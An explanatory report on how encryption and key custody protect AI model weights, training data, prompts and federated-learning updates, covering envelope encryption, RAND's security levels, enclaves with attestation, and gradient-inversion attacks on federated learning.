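# Encryption and key custody for AI model weights, training data, inference traffic and federated learning

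## Keys, custody and what they protect

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, which looks like random bytes to anyone without the right key. A key is a short string of bits, often 256, that can protect a file of any size. Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence encrypt their models, the data used to train them, and the questions people send them. Some person, machine or group must still be able to use each key, because ordinary computation requires unencrypted data. Key custody refers to who can use a decryption key, regardless of who owns the data or the disks that hold it.

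Four kinds of data need protecting. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, billions of them in a large one, and a thief who copies them can run the model without having paid for the training. Training data may consist of medical records, private messages or licensed text. Inference traffic is the prompts sent to a trained model and the answers it returns, which can include whatever a lawyer or a patient types. The fourth kind, updates, exists only in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays with its many holders. Each holder, or participant, works out how its own data would change the model and sends that change, the update, instead of the data.

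Model weights, training data, inference traffic and federated learning updates all pass through three states: stored, moving and in use. For example, a laptop encrypts a prompt and sends it to an AI company's server, which decrypts it. The processor then reads the plaintext prompt and plaintext weights from memory and computes an answer. The server encrypts the answer before sending it back, and may also write the prompt and answer to an encrypted log. This encryption protects the data from someone who taps the line or steals the disk, but not from someone who controls the running server. Encrypting stored and moving data is now routine, so most of the disagreement concerns data in use. Two techniques aim to protect it. Enclaves are programs or virtual machines whose memory the hardware encrypts and isolates from the machine's owner. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic directly on ciphertexts.

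### The cryptographic tools

Symmetric encryption uses one secret key both to encrypt and to decrypt, and it is fast enough to encrypt all of a model's weights. An attacker who cannot read the encrypted weights might still be able to alter them, so modern schemes add an integrity tag, a short check value that only a holder of the key can compute. If anyone changes even one bit of the ciphertext, the tag no longer matches and the recipient rejects the file.

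Public-key encryption works between parties who have never met and so share no secret key. It uses a pair of keys, a public key that anyone may have and encrypt with, and a private key that alone can decrypt the result. Because public-key encryption is slow, a sender normally generates a fresh symmetric key, encrypts the data with it, and encrypts only that symmetric key with the recipient's public key. Digital signatures also use a key pair. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that this owner signed exactly this message.

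A public key does not by itself show who owns it. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority that both sides trust, that a given public key belongs to a given hospital, company or website. The authorities and their rules make up a public key infrastructure.

Diffie-Hellman key agreement lets two parties arrive at a shared secret while an eavesdropper listens to every message. Suppose both know the numbers 29 and 2. Alice picks the secret 5 and sends 2⁵ mod 29, the remainder after dividing 32 by 29, which is 3. Bob picks the secret 9 and sends 2⁹ mod 29, which is 19. Alice computes 19⁵ mod 29, Bob computes 3⁹ mod 29, and both get 21. An eavesdropper can find the secrets by trying them all when the numbers are this small, but nobody has published a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when the numbers are 2,048 bits long.

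In a basic key exchange, neither side learns who is at the other end, so an attacker in the middle can run one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, and read everything that passes between them. This is a particular problem for federated learning because participants often have no direct connection to each other. *SoK*, a survey by Mansouri, Önen and colleagues of cryptographic protocols for adding up private updates, describes a common arrangement in which the central server forwards the participants' public keys, and notes that it relies on a trusted public key infrastructure. Without that infrastructure, the server could hand out keys it made itself and place itself between every pair of participants.

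### Who can use the key

Once a file is properly encrypted, a copy is of little use to anyone who can't use the key. An organisation can guard a 32-byte key far more strictly than a warehouse of disks, and it can make every encrypted copy unreadable at once by destroying the key. But the risk is also concentrated in the key, because anyone who can use it can decrypt any copy they obtain.

Large systems use layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights or records, and a wrapping key encrypts only data keys. A key management service stores the wrapping keys, controls who may use them and logs each use. An employee or program with permission can have the service decrypt a data key without seeing the wrapping key.

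More sophisticated cryptography does not settle who should hold the key. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) considers a scheme in which every participant encrypts its update homomorphically and the server adds up the ciphertexts, and it raises the question of "who holds the secret key". If the server holds it, the server can decrypt each participant's update. An outside party that never colludes with the server could hold it, but federated learning does not usually have such a party available. The remaining option is to split the key among the participants.

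### A round of federated learning

The survey by Avent and colleagues also gives the standard template for training, which repeats five steps:

1. The server selects participants from those available. A phone might report for duty only when it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The selected participants download the current weights and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
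4. The server, in this role called the aggregator, combines the updates, and may drop stragglers once enough participants have reported.
5. The aggregator applies the combined update to the model.

In the simplest version the update is a gradient: for every weight, a number giving how fast the model's error on the participant's data would rise if that weight grew slightly. With *c* participants sending gradients *G*₁ to *G*_c, and a step size η, the aggregator turns the old weights θ into new ones by

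θ_new = θ − η (*G*₁ + … + *G*_c) / *c*.

In federated averaging, a widely used variant, each participant may take several such steps on its own data and then send only the total change.

Training across phones and training across hospitals both follow this template but differ in almost everything else that matters for keys. The best-known production systems run on phones, according to the interview study *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025). One trains models for Google's Gboard keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an older version of that system trained a Japanese language model in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work,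 and 6.5 million received work but never finished it.

*Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) explains that hospitals turn to federated learning because a disease may have many patients in total, but their records are scattered across health systems that cannot easily pool them. These federations can have only a few sites. The BloodCounts! consortium, described in *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026), has five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* covers 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Its federated models predicted deaths and infections nearly as well as models trained on the pooled records, and substantially better than models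 that each site trained alone.

In federated learning, a hospital can register under its own name, obtain a certificate, keep a key for years and take part in every round. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and the server has no lasting identifier for it. Avent and colleagues expect 5% or more of the phones in a round to drop out before the end. A protocol that cannot finish without every participant's key may therefore suit six clinics, but with phones it would stall in nearly every round.

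### What an update gives away

The raw data never leaves the participant, but an attacker can sometimes recover it from the update, which is computed from that data. Suppose a participant trains on a single picture. A neuron in the model's first layer receives the pixel values **x**, computes *z* = **w**·**x** + *b* from its weights **w** and bias *b*, and passes *z* on only if it is positive. If *s* is the derivative of the model's error with respect to *z*, then by the chain rule the gradient is *s***x** for the weights and *s* for the bias. If *s* is not zero, an attacker who sees both gradients can divide the first by the second to recover the picture.

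With a batch of pictures, each neuron's gradient is a sum over all the pictures that activated it, so the division yields a meaningless blend unless only one picture did. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to separate some of these blends. The attacker first recovers each picture that was the only one to activate some neuron. Using its copy of the model, it calculates what those pictures added to the gradient and subtracts it. This may leave a single picture on a neuron that two had activated, and the process repeats. Before each subtraction, the attacker checks the candidate picture by simulating its effect on the model and comparing the result with the observed gradient, so it can confirm a recovery without the original.

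An aggregator that only watched, without altering the model, recovered exact images from a single gradient. For ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, it recovered on average 99.7% of the images in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. It recovered fewer handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, 48.4% in batches of 64 and 1.7% in batches of 128. When the aggregator altered the first layer before sending out the model, it recovered 98% of ImageNet images in batches of 300.

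The results come from a small two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer and random starting weights, using one gradient step per batch. The method also needs a first layer in which every neuron receives the whole input, which most image models do not have, and Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave federated averaging to future work. The figures therefore do not measure how much data a production server could have extracted from real phones. They still show that a bare update can contain the data in full, so a system designer has to treat the update like the data itself.

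### The opponents

Encrypting data in storage and in transit works well against an outside thief who breaks into a server, taps a connection or steals a disk, provided the keys are kept elsewhere. An insider is harder to stop, because an employee with permission to use a key doesn't need to steal it. When an AI company rents machines from a cloud host, the host controls the hardware and the lowest layers of software, and on an ordinary machine it can read the memory of any program running there.

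The aggregator can read every update unless the updates are hidden from it. How much it can learn depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious aggregator does, and only studies what it receives, whereas a malicious one also breaks the rules, for example by sending out a doctored model. Malicious attacks can extract much more, but participants may detect them if they can audit the model, as *TIGER* (2026), a paper on reconstructing data from the gradients of language models, notes. Opponents may also collude by pooling what they know. A standard case in the literature is an aggregator colluding with a few participants.

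A fellow participant never receives anyone else's update, but it does receive the model before and after each round, and the difference gives it the average gradient *G*. If it knows the number of participants *c* and its own gradient *G*_own, it can calculate the average of all the others' gradients as (*cG* − *G*_own)/(*c* − 1). Starting from this average, *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar cycle of recovering, checking and subtracting to language models, and recovered up to 80.2% of the other participants' sentences word for word.

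The attack works fully on only one family of model designs, and recovery falls towards zero as the aggregate grows very large. In a test with 128 sentences from four participants, it recovered 100. Adding random noise to the gradient cut that to none at every noise level tried, but capping the gradient's size made no difference. Hiding individual updates from the aggregator does not protect against this attacker, who works from the combined result, or against engineers and customers who receive the finished model. The usual defence against them is differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated to limit what a result can reveal about any one person.

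### Three answers

One option is to leave the keys with the operator, the company that runs the machines or the AI service. Defenders of this arrangement point out that the operator must see plaintext anyway if it runs a model by ordinary means. They add that a single responsible party can restore lost keys, investigate abuse and repair a broken service at any hour. Access rules and logs restrain the staff, while contract, law and reputation restrain the company. Cryptographers also rely on contract, law and reputation. *FLiPD*, by Chandran, Önen and Schneider, assumes that these will keep two separately managed aggregators from pooling their data.

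Supporters of verified hardware would release keys only to an enclave that has shown which software it started with through an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. Gboard's new system works this way. Phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form, and a key service running in enclaves gives decryption keys only to programs already listed in a public log. Daly and colleagues stress that outsiders can inspect those programs, whereas phone owners could not verify what the old server did. The new system also has practical benefits. For the Japanese model, it collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. Daly and colleagues concede that current enclaves have known security limitations.

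The third camp wants no outsider, however well certified, to be able to read an individual contribution. In secure aggregation, participants mask their updates so that the aggregator can compute only the sum. Alternatively, they split a decryption key so that it works only when enough of them cooperate. Mansouri and colleagues, who counted 37 cryptographic schemes for federated learning, say the aggregator should learn nothing beyond what the sum implies. They object to enclaves because these require strong trust assumptions, but the methods they prefer also require participants to trust one another and whoever vouches for the public keys.

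Zachary Garrett and Daniel Ramage of Google have co-authored papers supporting each of the last two positions. In 2019 they joined Avent and colleagues in arguing that defences should fail gracefully. The group called sending raw training examples to an enclave "strongly dispreferred" to sending updates, because a broken enclave would expose less if it received only updates. Garrett and Ramage also co-authored the 2026 paper on the new Gboard system, in which phones send their raw examples to enclaves. Reconstruction attacks have weakened the 2019 argument, since a bare update may reveal much of what the examples would. The argument still has some force, because an update can never reveal more than the examples behind it and often reveals much less.

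## Leaving the keys with the operator

An operator that runs a model by ordinary means already sees the plaintext, so letting it hold the keys as well gives away less than it might seem. Encryption slows the system very little, because modern processors have built-in instructions for AES, the standard symmetric cipher, and a single core can decrypt gigabytes a second. The operator can also restore lost keys from a backup and check every use of the wrapping keys in a single log.

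Engineers and researchers also need the plaintext for their work. The American research organisation RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings, give users full access to the weights. Engineers also need to see prompts, because a garbled answer is hard to explain without the question. Prompts are also the main evidence of misuse. OpenAI argues in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. It adds that some recent deployments of advanced models required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring. An operator that could not read its own data would need new tools for debugging, research and detecting misuse, and would probably be slower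 to notice a fault.

### Encrypting a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, it takes up 1 TB. Operators commonly protect these files with AES-GCM, which encrypts the data and computes an integrity tag in the same pass.

Each AES-GCM encryption needs a nonce, a number that must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM splits the data into 16-byte blocks and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, so one nonce covers at most 2³² − 2 blocks, or just under 64 GiB (a GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 1.07 billion). The checkpoint is more than 14 times that size, so it needs at least 15 chunks. Much smaller chunks work better, because a server should not use any part of a chunk until it has checked the tag for the whole chunk, and many machines can fetch small chunks in parallel. At 64 MiB each, the file makes 14,902 chunks. A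 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag for every chunk add about 417 kB to the terabyte.

The program that saves the checkpoint works through four steps:

1. It generates a fresh random data key of 256 bits, which is 32 bytes.
2. It encrypts each chunk with the data key, using the chunk's number as the nonce. The tag also covers the checkpoint's name and the total number of chunks, so nobody can drop chunks or swap in others unnoticed.
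3. It sends the data key over an encrypted connection to the key management service, which encrypts it with a wrapping key and sends back the result.
4. It stores the wrapped data key next to the chunks and erases the plaintext data key from its memory.

Engineers call this envelope encryption. To load the model, a server sends the wrapped data key to the service and proves its identity. The service checks an access policy, which might let only the production servers in one data centre use this wrapping key. If the policy allows the request, the service unwraps the data key, logs the server's name and the time, and returns the data key. The server then decrypts the chunks into memory, checking each tag as it goes.

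The wrapping key normally stays inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that generates keys and does the wrapping and unwrapping. An administrator who copied the key management service's disks would still not have the wrapping key. Data keys, however, leave the service, because a module built to handle short keys cannot decrypt a terabyte of data for every server that requests it. After one approved request, a server can decrypt the whole checkpoint, and the log contains a single entry.

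Layering also makes the wrapping key easy to replace. The hardware security module unwraps the 32-byte data key with the old wrapping key and wraps it with the new one, leaving the encrypted terabyte unchanged. A company with 10,000 checkpoints would re-encrypt 320 kB of data keys. Changing the data key takes longer because a program has to read, decrypt, re-encrypt and write all 14,902 chunks. At 1 GB per second, that takes about 17 minutes for each stored copy.

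Neither change stops someone who has already copied both the encrypted checkpoint and its data key from reading that copy. A new data key helps only if the thief has the old one but has not yet copied the file. Companies routinely change wrapping keys to limit how many files a single leaked key could open.

Training data raises a different problem, because many machines read it at once. Suppose 1,000 machines share a collection of 100,000 files from 40 hospitals. If one data key encrypts the whole collection, a break-in at any machine exposes that key. If each file has its own key, a machine needs only the keys to the files it is reading, but the service must answer 100,000 requests each time the machines go through the data. One key per hospital is a compromise. If every machine fetches all 40 keys once and keeps them in memory, the service answers 40,000 requests in total, but an intruder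 on one machine could again collect every key.

If each hospital has its own key, the operator can also destroy just that key when the hospital withdraws. This makes the hospital's encrypted records unreadable, including those in forgotten backups. The operator still has to delete any plaintext copies, and a model trained on the records keeps whatever it learned from them.

The integrity tags don't fully protect the data here either, because anyone with the data key can alter a record and compute a valid new tag. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a joint publication of American, British, Australian and New Zealand security agencies, therefore recommends digital signatures. The supplier signs the original data, and whoever later revises it signs the revision, so a changed record can be traced to a person.

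### Keys that the customer controls

Many cloud services offer customer-managed keys, where the customer controls the wrapping key and the service stores the data. The customer sets the access policy, sees a log of requests, and can withdraw the service's permission at any time. A hospital in a dispute with its supplier can therefore cut off access to its records without waiting for the supplier to delete them.

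But the service still decrypts the records to compute on them, so the customer has to let the service's software use the key. An intruder who controls that software, or an employee who can change it, can read the records. A court could also order the company to read them. In each case the customer's log might contain only ordinary requests from the service. Withdrawing permission stops the service from unwrapping more data keys, but does not erase the data keys and plaintext already in its machines' memory.

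Zero data retention limits how long the operator holds the plaintext. OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review because the law requires it to report such material. A thief who breaks in later cannot steal prompts that the company did not keep. However, customers have to rely on the contract for this, because encryption cannot show them whether the server saved a copy.

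In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was developing an option to store customers' content under keys that the customers control. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys, and automated systems would look for misuse and report only limited signals to the company. Unless those systems compute directly on ciphertexts, which OpenAI does not claim, they must be able to decrypt the content. The option would protect customers from an employee browsing stored files, but they would still depend on what the software does and on who can change it.

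### Official requirements

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their obligations under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may demonstrate compliance by other means. The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

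Signatories to the code commit to keeping a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into non-persistent memory. They review the permissions of people and software with access at least every six months, restrict how many people can reach the weights without a hardened interface, and use methods such as output limits. A developer is exempt if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

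The code is unusually specific about where encryption keys should be kept, naming the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip fitted to an individual computer. The chip is far too slow to decrypt a terabyte, but it can protect the data key. A company with 1,000 servers could store 1,000 wrapped copies of the data key, one for each server's chip, which would take up a few hundred kilobytes at most. It would also need a wrapped copy that does not depend on any of those chips, because otherwise it could not decrypt the model if it lost the servers.

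NSA and its partner agencies advise organisations that use AI to use AES-256 in storage, on the network and during processing, and to choose storage devices certified to FIPS 140-3, the American government's standard for cryptographic equipment. Protecting data during processing requires enclaves, which the agencies recommend separately.

### A thief with an authorised account

Encryption offers no protection against a thief who logs in as someone with permission to decrypt, because the key management service unwraps the data key for any authorized account. In one case that RAND cites, intruders broke into the home computer of an employee of LastPass, a password manager company, and then stole its corporate vault. They got in through a flaw in a media program that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Insiders may also cooperate without knowing whom they are helping. RAND warns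 that a foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company is too secretive.

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Opponent it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication for sensitive accounts |
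| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | 256-bit encryption, keys in a key management system, logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, no direct reading of the weights, several approvers for each full copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware, enclaves |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, no means of recovering a lost key |

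Encryption with properly managed keys is first included at SL2, a level that RAND does not expect to withstand insiders. Most of the measures added at higher levels address what a person can do once the weights are in plaintext. SL5 also gives up key recovery, one of the main advantages of leaving keys with the operator, because any system for recovering a lost key gives a thief another way in.

At SL3, even authorised users can work with the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. A function that returns a single weight doesn't prevent copying, because a program can call it 500 billion times. RAND's alternatives include letting researchers run any code they like on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out.

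The size of the checkpoint then helps the defender. Transferring the 1 TB file takes about 13 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit link, but would take 285 years at RAND's example rate of 400 kB an hour. A thief might instead steal a version compressed to 4 bits per weight, which often performs decently, but those 250 GB would still take 71 years.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a more convenient monthly allowance of 1 GB, with no more than about 50 such accounts. Extracting the compressed version would take almost 21 years through one stolen account, or five months through all 50. Such a limit therefore protects well against one corrupt or careless researcher, but much less well against an intruder who has taken over the system that manages the accounts. Building the limit into hardware, as SL4 requires, at least prevents that intruder from raising it with a software command.

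The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work. Limiting output is harder for a public service, since its servers must send answers to all its customers. The experts also disagreed about whether the company must drastically cut the number of people with access, for instance to a few dozen. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure otherwise, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

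Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted several of these measures in 2025. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls introduced under a company standard called ASL-3. An employee who needs the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also began limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to extract a model before being detected.

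Two-person approval works well against a single stolen account, because the thief must also deceive or compromise a colleague. It is less effective against an employee with a plausible reason to need the weights, since the second person approves the stated reason and may never see what the employee does next. Anthropic's standard reflected this limit. It covered insiders without access to systems that process the weights, but excluded those who had such access or could request it. Some critics doubt that the company met even this standard. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the company's reading of which attackers the standard covers.

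Practice elsewhere may be looser. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 already prohibits this, and a key management service's policies cannot protect a plaintext file on a laptop.

RAND's levels have nevertheless become a common standard for comparison. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, reports that the top security level in Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework corresponds roughly to SL5, and that a 2025 paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs builds on SL4 and SL5. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach, proposing five similar levels for the techniques behind AI systems. These techniques are harder to protect by encryption because someone may be able to explain a valuable one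 in a short conversation.

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 unachievable. The most detailed attempt to change that comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that works with security engineers from leading AI companies. By 2028 or 2029, it wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

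Under the draft, the weights stay on isolated networks, and hardware caps how fast data can leave those networks. Transfers too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them, and the company can enforce this by splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. The AI chips store their own keys where the host computer cannot read them.

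These measures would be costly, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the measures might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also report that AI chips do not yet meet the requirements, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

That last doubt applies wherever releasing a key depends on trusting a person. RAND's SL4 is meant to remove that dependence. As elsiejang1 describes it, the enclave generates the key that encrypts the weights and never lets it out. The enclave runs only audited, signed code that can return the model's answers but not the weights. A thief with an engineer's account could then query the model but not obtain the key.

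## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

Supporters of enclaves want prompts and training data to have the protection that SL4 gives the weights. A cloud host can normally read its customers' data through the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into many customers' virtual machines. An enclave prevents this by keeping the plaintext only in a protected area that the hypervisor can't read. A remote party can check what code runs in that area before handing over a key.

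The arrangement is most useful when several parties with different secrets share one machine. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes this problem in detail. Suppose a hospital sends records to a model whose developer rents servers from a cloud host. The developer wants to hide the weights from the host and the hospital. The hospital wants to hide the records from the host and the developer. The host wants to assure both that it can see neither the weights nor the records. If any one of them held all the keys, the other two would have to trust it. An enclave lets them give their secrets to a program instead, as long as each can inspect the program and none can change it unnoticed.

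A service may protect only the weights or only the prompts. For example, a developer could hide its weights from the host and still read every prompt. Even if both are protected, the host can switch off the enclave at any time, or delay or discard data going in and out. All three parties also depend on the chip's manufacturer and on the program having no serious flaws.

### Encrypted memory and signed measurements

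A processor that supports enclaves generates a memory encryption key inside the chip and never reveals it to software. It encrypts the enclave's data on the way out to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the enclave's program works on plaintext, while a hypervisor that copies the memory gets ciphertext. The processor also disables the breakpoints and traces that engineers normally use to inspect a running program. According to the *Confidential Computing Primer* from Cohere, an AI company that sells such a service, the hardware destroys the keys when the enclave shuts down.

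Intel's older technology, SGX, protects a single process. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can move existing software in with few changes. But the virtual machine also contains an entire operating system, and a flaw anywhere in that system could expose the data.

Isolation would shelter a malicious program just as well as an honest one, so the hardware also measures the software as it loads. It uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Nobody can practically find two files with the same fingerprint. In a common design, the machine takes the fingerprint of each component before starting it (firmware, then the core of the operating system, then the application) and folds it into a running value:

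m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(component)),

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The final value, the measurement, depends on every component and on their order. A malicious component can't hide itself afterwards, because software can only fold more values in and has no practical way to steer the result back to the expected one.

The attestation is a short document that records the measurement, the processor's firmware version and whether the enclave can be debugged. The processor signs it with a private key rooted in a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, certifies the matching public key, and a chain of further certificates links that key to a root key that the manufacturer publishes. Anyone who checks the chain can confirm that a genuine chip of that type signed the document. The manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip it no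 longer trusts.

A measurement is of little use until someone knows which source code produces it. If only the developer compiles the enclave program, the hospital can't rule out that it contains code to save the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical binary file. The developer, the host and the hospital can then each compile the program and compare the results. Publishing the source needn't reveal anything about the model, because the enclave program is a generic loader that receives the model's weights and architecture as encrypted data.

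The attestation also can't show that the code is safe. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, a company that sells enclave software, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*: "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function." An attacker who exploits a flaw after launch doesn't change the measurement. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports such an attack on the provider NEAR AI in November 2026.

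### Bringing in the GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. If the enclave covers only the main processor, prompts and weights have to cross to the GPU in plaintext, over a connection the host can tap. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe ways to reserve that connection for the enclave when the GPU has no protection of its own, but the data still crosses it unencrypted, and they call the approach "not airtight".

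Some newer GPUs, including Nvidia's H100 in its confidential computing mode, have their own enclave features. When the machine starts, the processor's enclave and the GPU set up an encrypted session. The enclave encrypts everything it sends, and the GPU decrypts it, computes, and encrypts the results before returning them. The GPU also blocks other devices from reading its memory. In principle, data from outside could be encrypted directly to the GPU. The main processor would then only pass along ciphertext and wouldn't need an enclave.

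The GPU also signs an attestation covering its hardware model, firmware and debugging settings. Whoever releases the key needs to see both the processor's attestation and the GPU's. Otherwise, the host could pair a genuine processor enclave with a GPU whose protection is switched off.

A 1 TB checkpoint needs at least 13 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, and more in practice, because the GPUs also need memory for the computation itself. While computing an answer, the GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results over the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design, which is a considerable gap for the largest models.

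### Releasing the key to the weights

The model owner begins with envelope encryption, as an operator would for any checkpoint, and puts the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key in the host's storage. When a server needs the model, the key passes to it in six steps:

1. The host starts the enclave with the loader program, and the hardware measures it.
2. The enclave generates a fresh key pair and asks the key management service for a challenge, a random number that the service will accept only once. Engineers call this a nonce too, though its purpose here is to show that the attestation is recent.
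3. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the measurement, the challenge and the enclave's public key.
4. The key management service checks the signature, the chain of certificates and the challenge, and compares the measurements of the processor's software and the GPU with a list in its policy.
5. If everything matches, the service unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back through the host.
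6. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, then decrypts the weights, checks their integrity tags and loads them onto the GPU.

The host relays every message but cannot read the secrets. The challenge stops it from reusing an old attestation, such as one from an enclave whose private key an attacker later extracted. The signature also covers the enclave's public key. If it covered only the measurement, the host could forward a genuine enclave's attestation with a public key of its own, and the service would encrypt the data key for the host.

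*OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source system for running language models in enclaves, shows how the binding works on an Intel processor. The attestation has a field that the enclave can fill before signing. It holds

r = SHA-512(challenge ‖ public key),

where SHA-512 is a standard hash function. The recipient computes the same hash from the challenge and the public key it received, and rejects the key if the result differs from r. This does the job of a certificate without requiring any further authority to vouch for the enclave's key.

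The security of the whole procedure depends on the key management service. Of the three places to run it that Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider, the easiest is the cloud host's own service, which may already support attestation checks. However, an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could edit the policy to give themselves access, then decrypt the weights outside any enclave. The host could also bypass the policy, since it runs the service. Running the service on the model owner's own machines avoids depending on the host, but the owner's engineers have to write the attestation checks themselves, and a mistake there could release the key to a fake enclave.

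The last option is to keep the key inside the enclave itself, as SL4 and SL5 effectively require. This is the hardest option to operate because some enclaves have no permanent storage. If the only copy of a key is in the enclave's encrypted memory, restarting the machine destroys it.

If engineers discover a flaw in version 12 of the loader and install version 13, they must also remove version 12's measurement from the policy's list. Otherwise, an attacker could start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the flaw. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key management service disconnected except when a server has to load the weights.

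These measures protect the weights only during inference. A developer that trained the model outside an enclave still has plaintext copies, and a thief would look for those first. To remove that risk, the developer would have to destroy the plaintext copies after encrypting the weights, or train the model inside enclaves.

### A standard for weights on other people's machines

Some customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure, such as a cloud that keeps data within their country. The developer then has little more than a contract to stop the customer from copying the weights. In September 2026, OPAQUE published an open standard for such cases, the Weight Custody Manifest. Enclave services usually protect the customer, but Siddique said this standard "protects the model from the customer".

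The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies them and lists which software measurements and hardware may receive the key. The model's builder and a custodian who runs the key service both sign it. The service follows much the same procedure as above, with a single-use challenge and a key sealed to one particular enclave. It also issues time-limited permission. If the enclave fails to renew this permission on schedule, it must stop serving the model and erase the key.

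Siddique acknowledges that much of this depends on the deployment. The enclave needs a suitable clock, presumably because a customer could otherwise postpone the deadline by slowing the clock. A program's record that it erased the key also does not show that the key is gone from memory.

Anyone can run the standard's public demonstration, but it doesn't test hardware. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), it runs the key service and the supposed enclave in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestations and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it with an approved measurement, the service released the key, but it refused after he changed the measurement. The standard's 91 public test cases also passed, but they rely on synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs.

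OPAQUE, which wrote the standard, says it has carried out the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. The public tests are good evidence that the rules are consistent and that the software applies them, but the evidence from real chips comes from OPAQUE itself. The key service also cannot recognise an attacker who has extracted a signing key from a chip, as researchers have done in physical attacks.

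### Sending a prompt

Encryption usually protects a prompt only until it reaches the edge of the operator's network, where a machine decrypts it and passes it on. To keep the operator from reading the prompt, the user's device has to encrypt it to a key that only the enclave holds.

In OpenPcc, each enclave generates its key pair at startup. A gateway between the user and the enclaves stores recent attestations and directs traffic but never holds a key that could decrypt a prompt. When a user starts a session, the gateway sends the user's device an enclave's public key and an attestation that covers both the processor and the GPU. An Intel verification service has already checked the evidence and signed the result.

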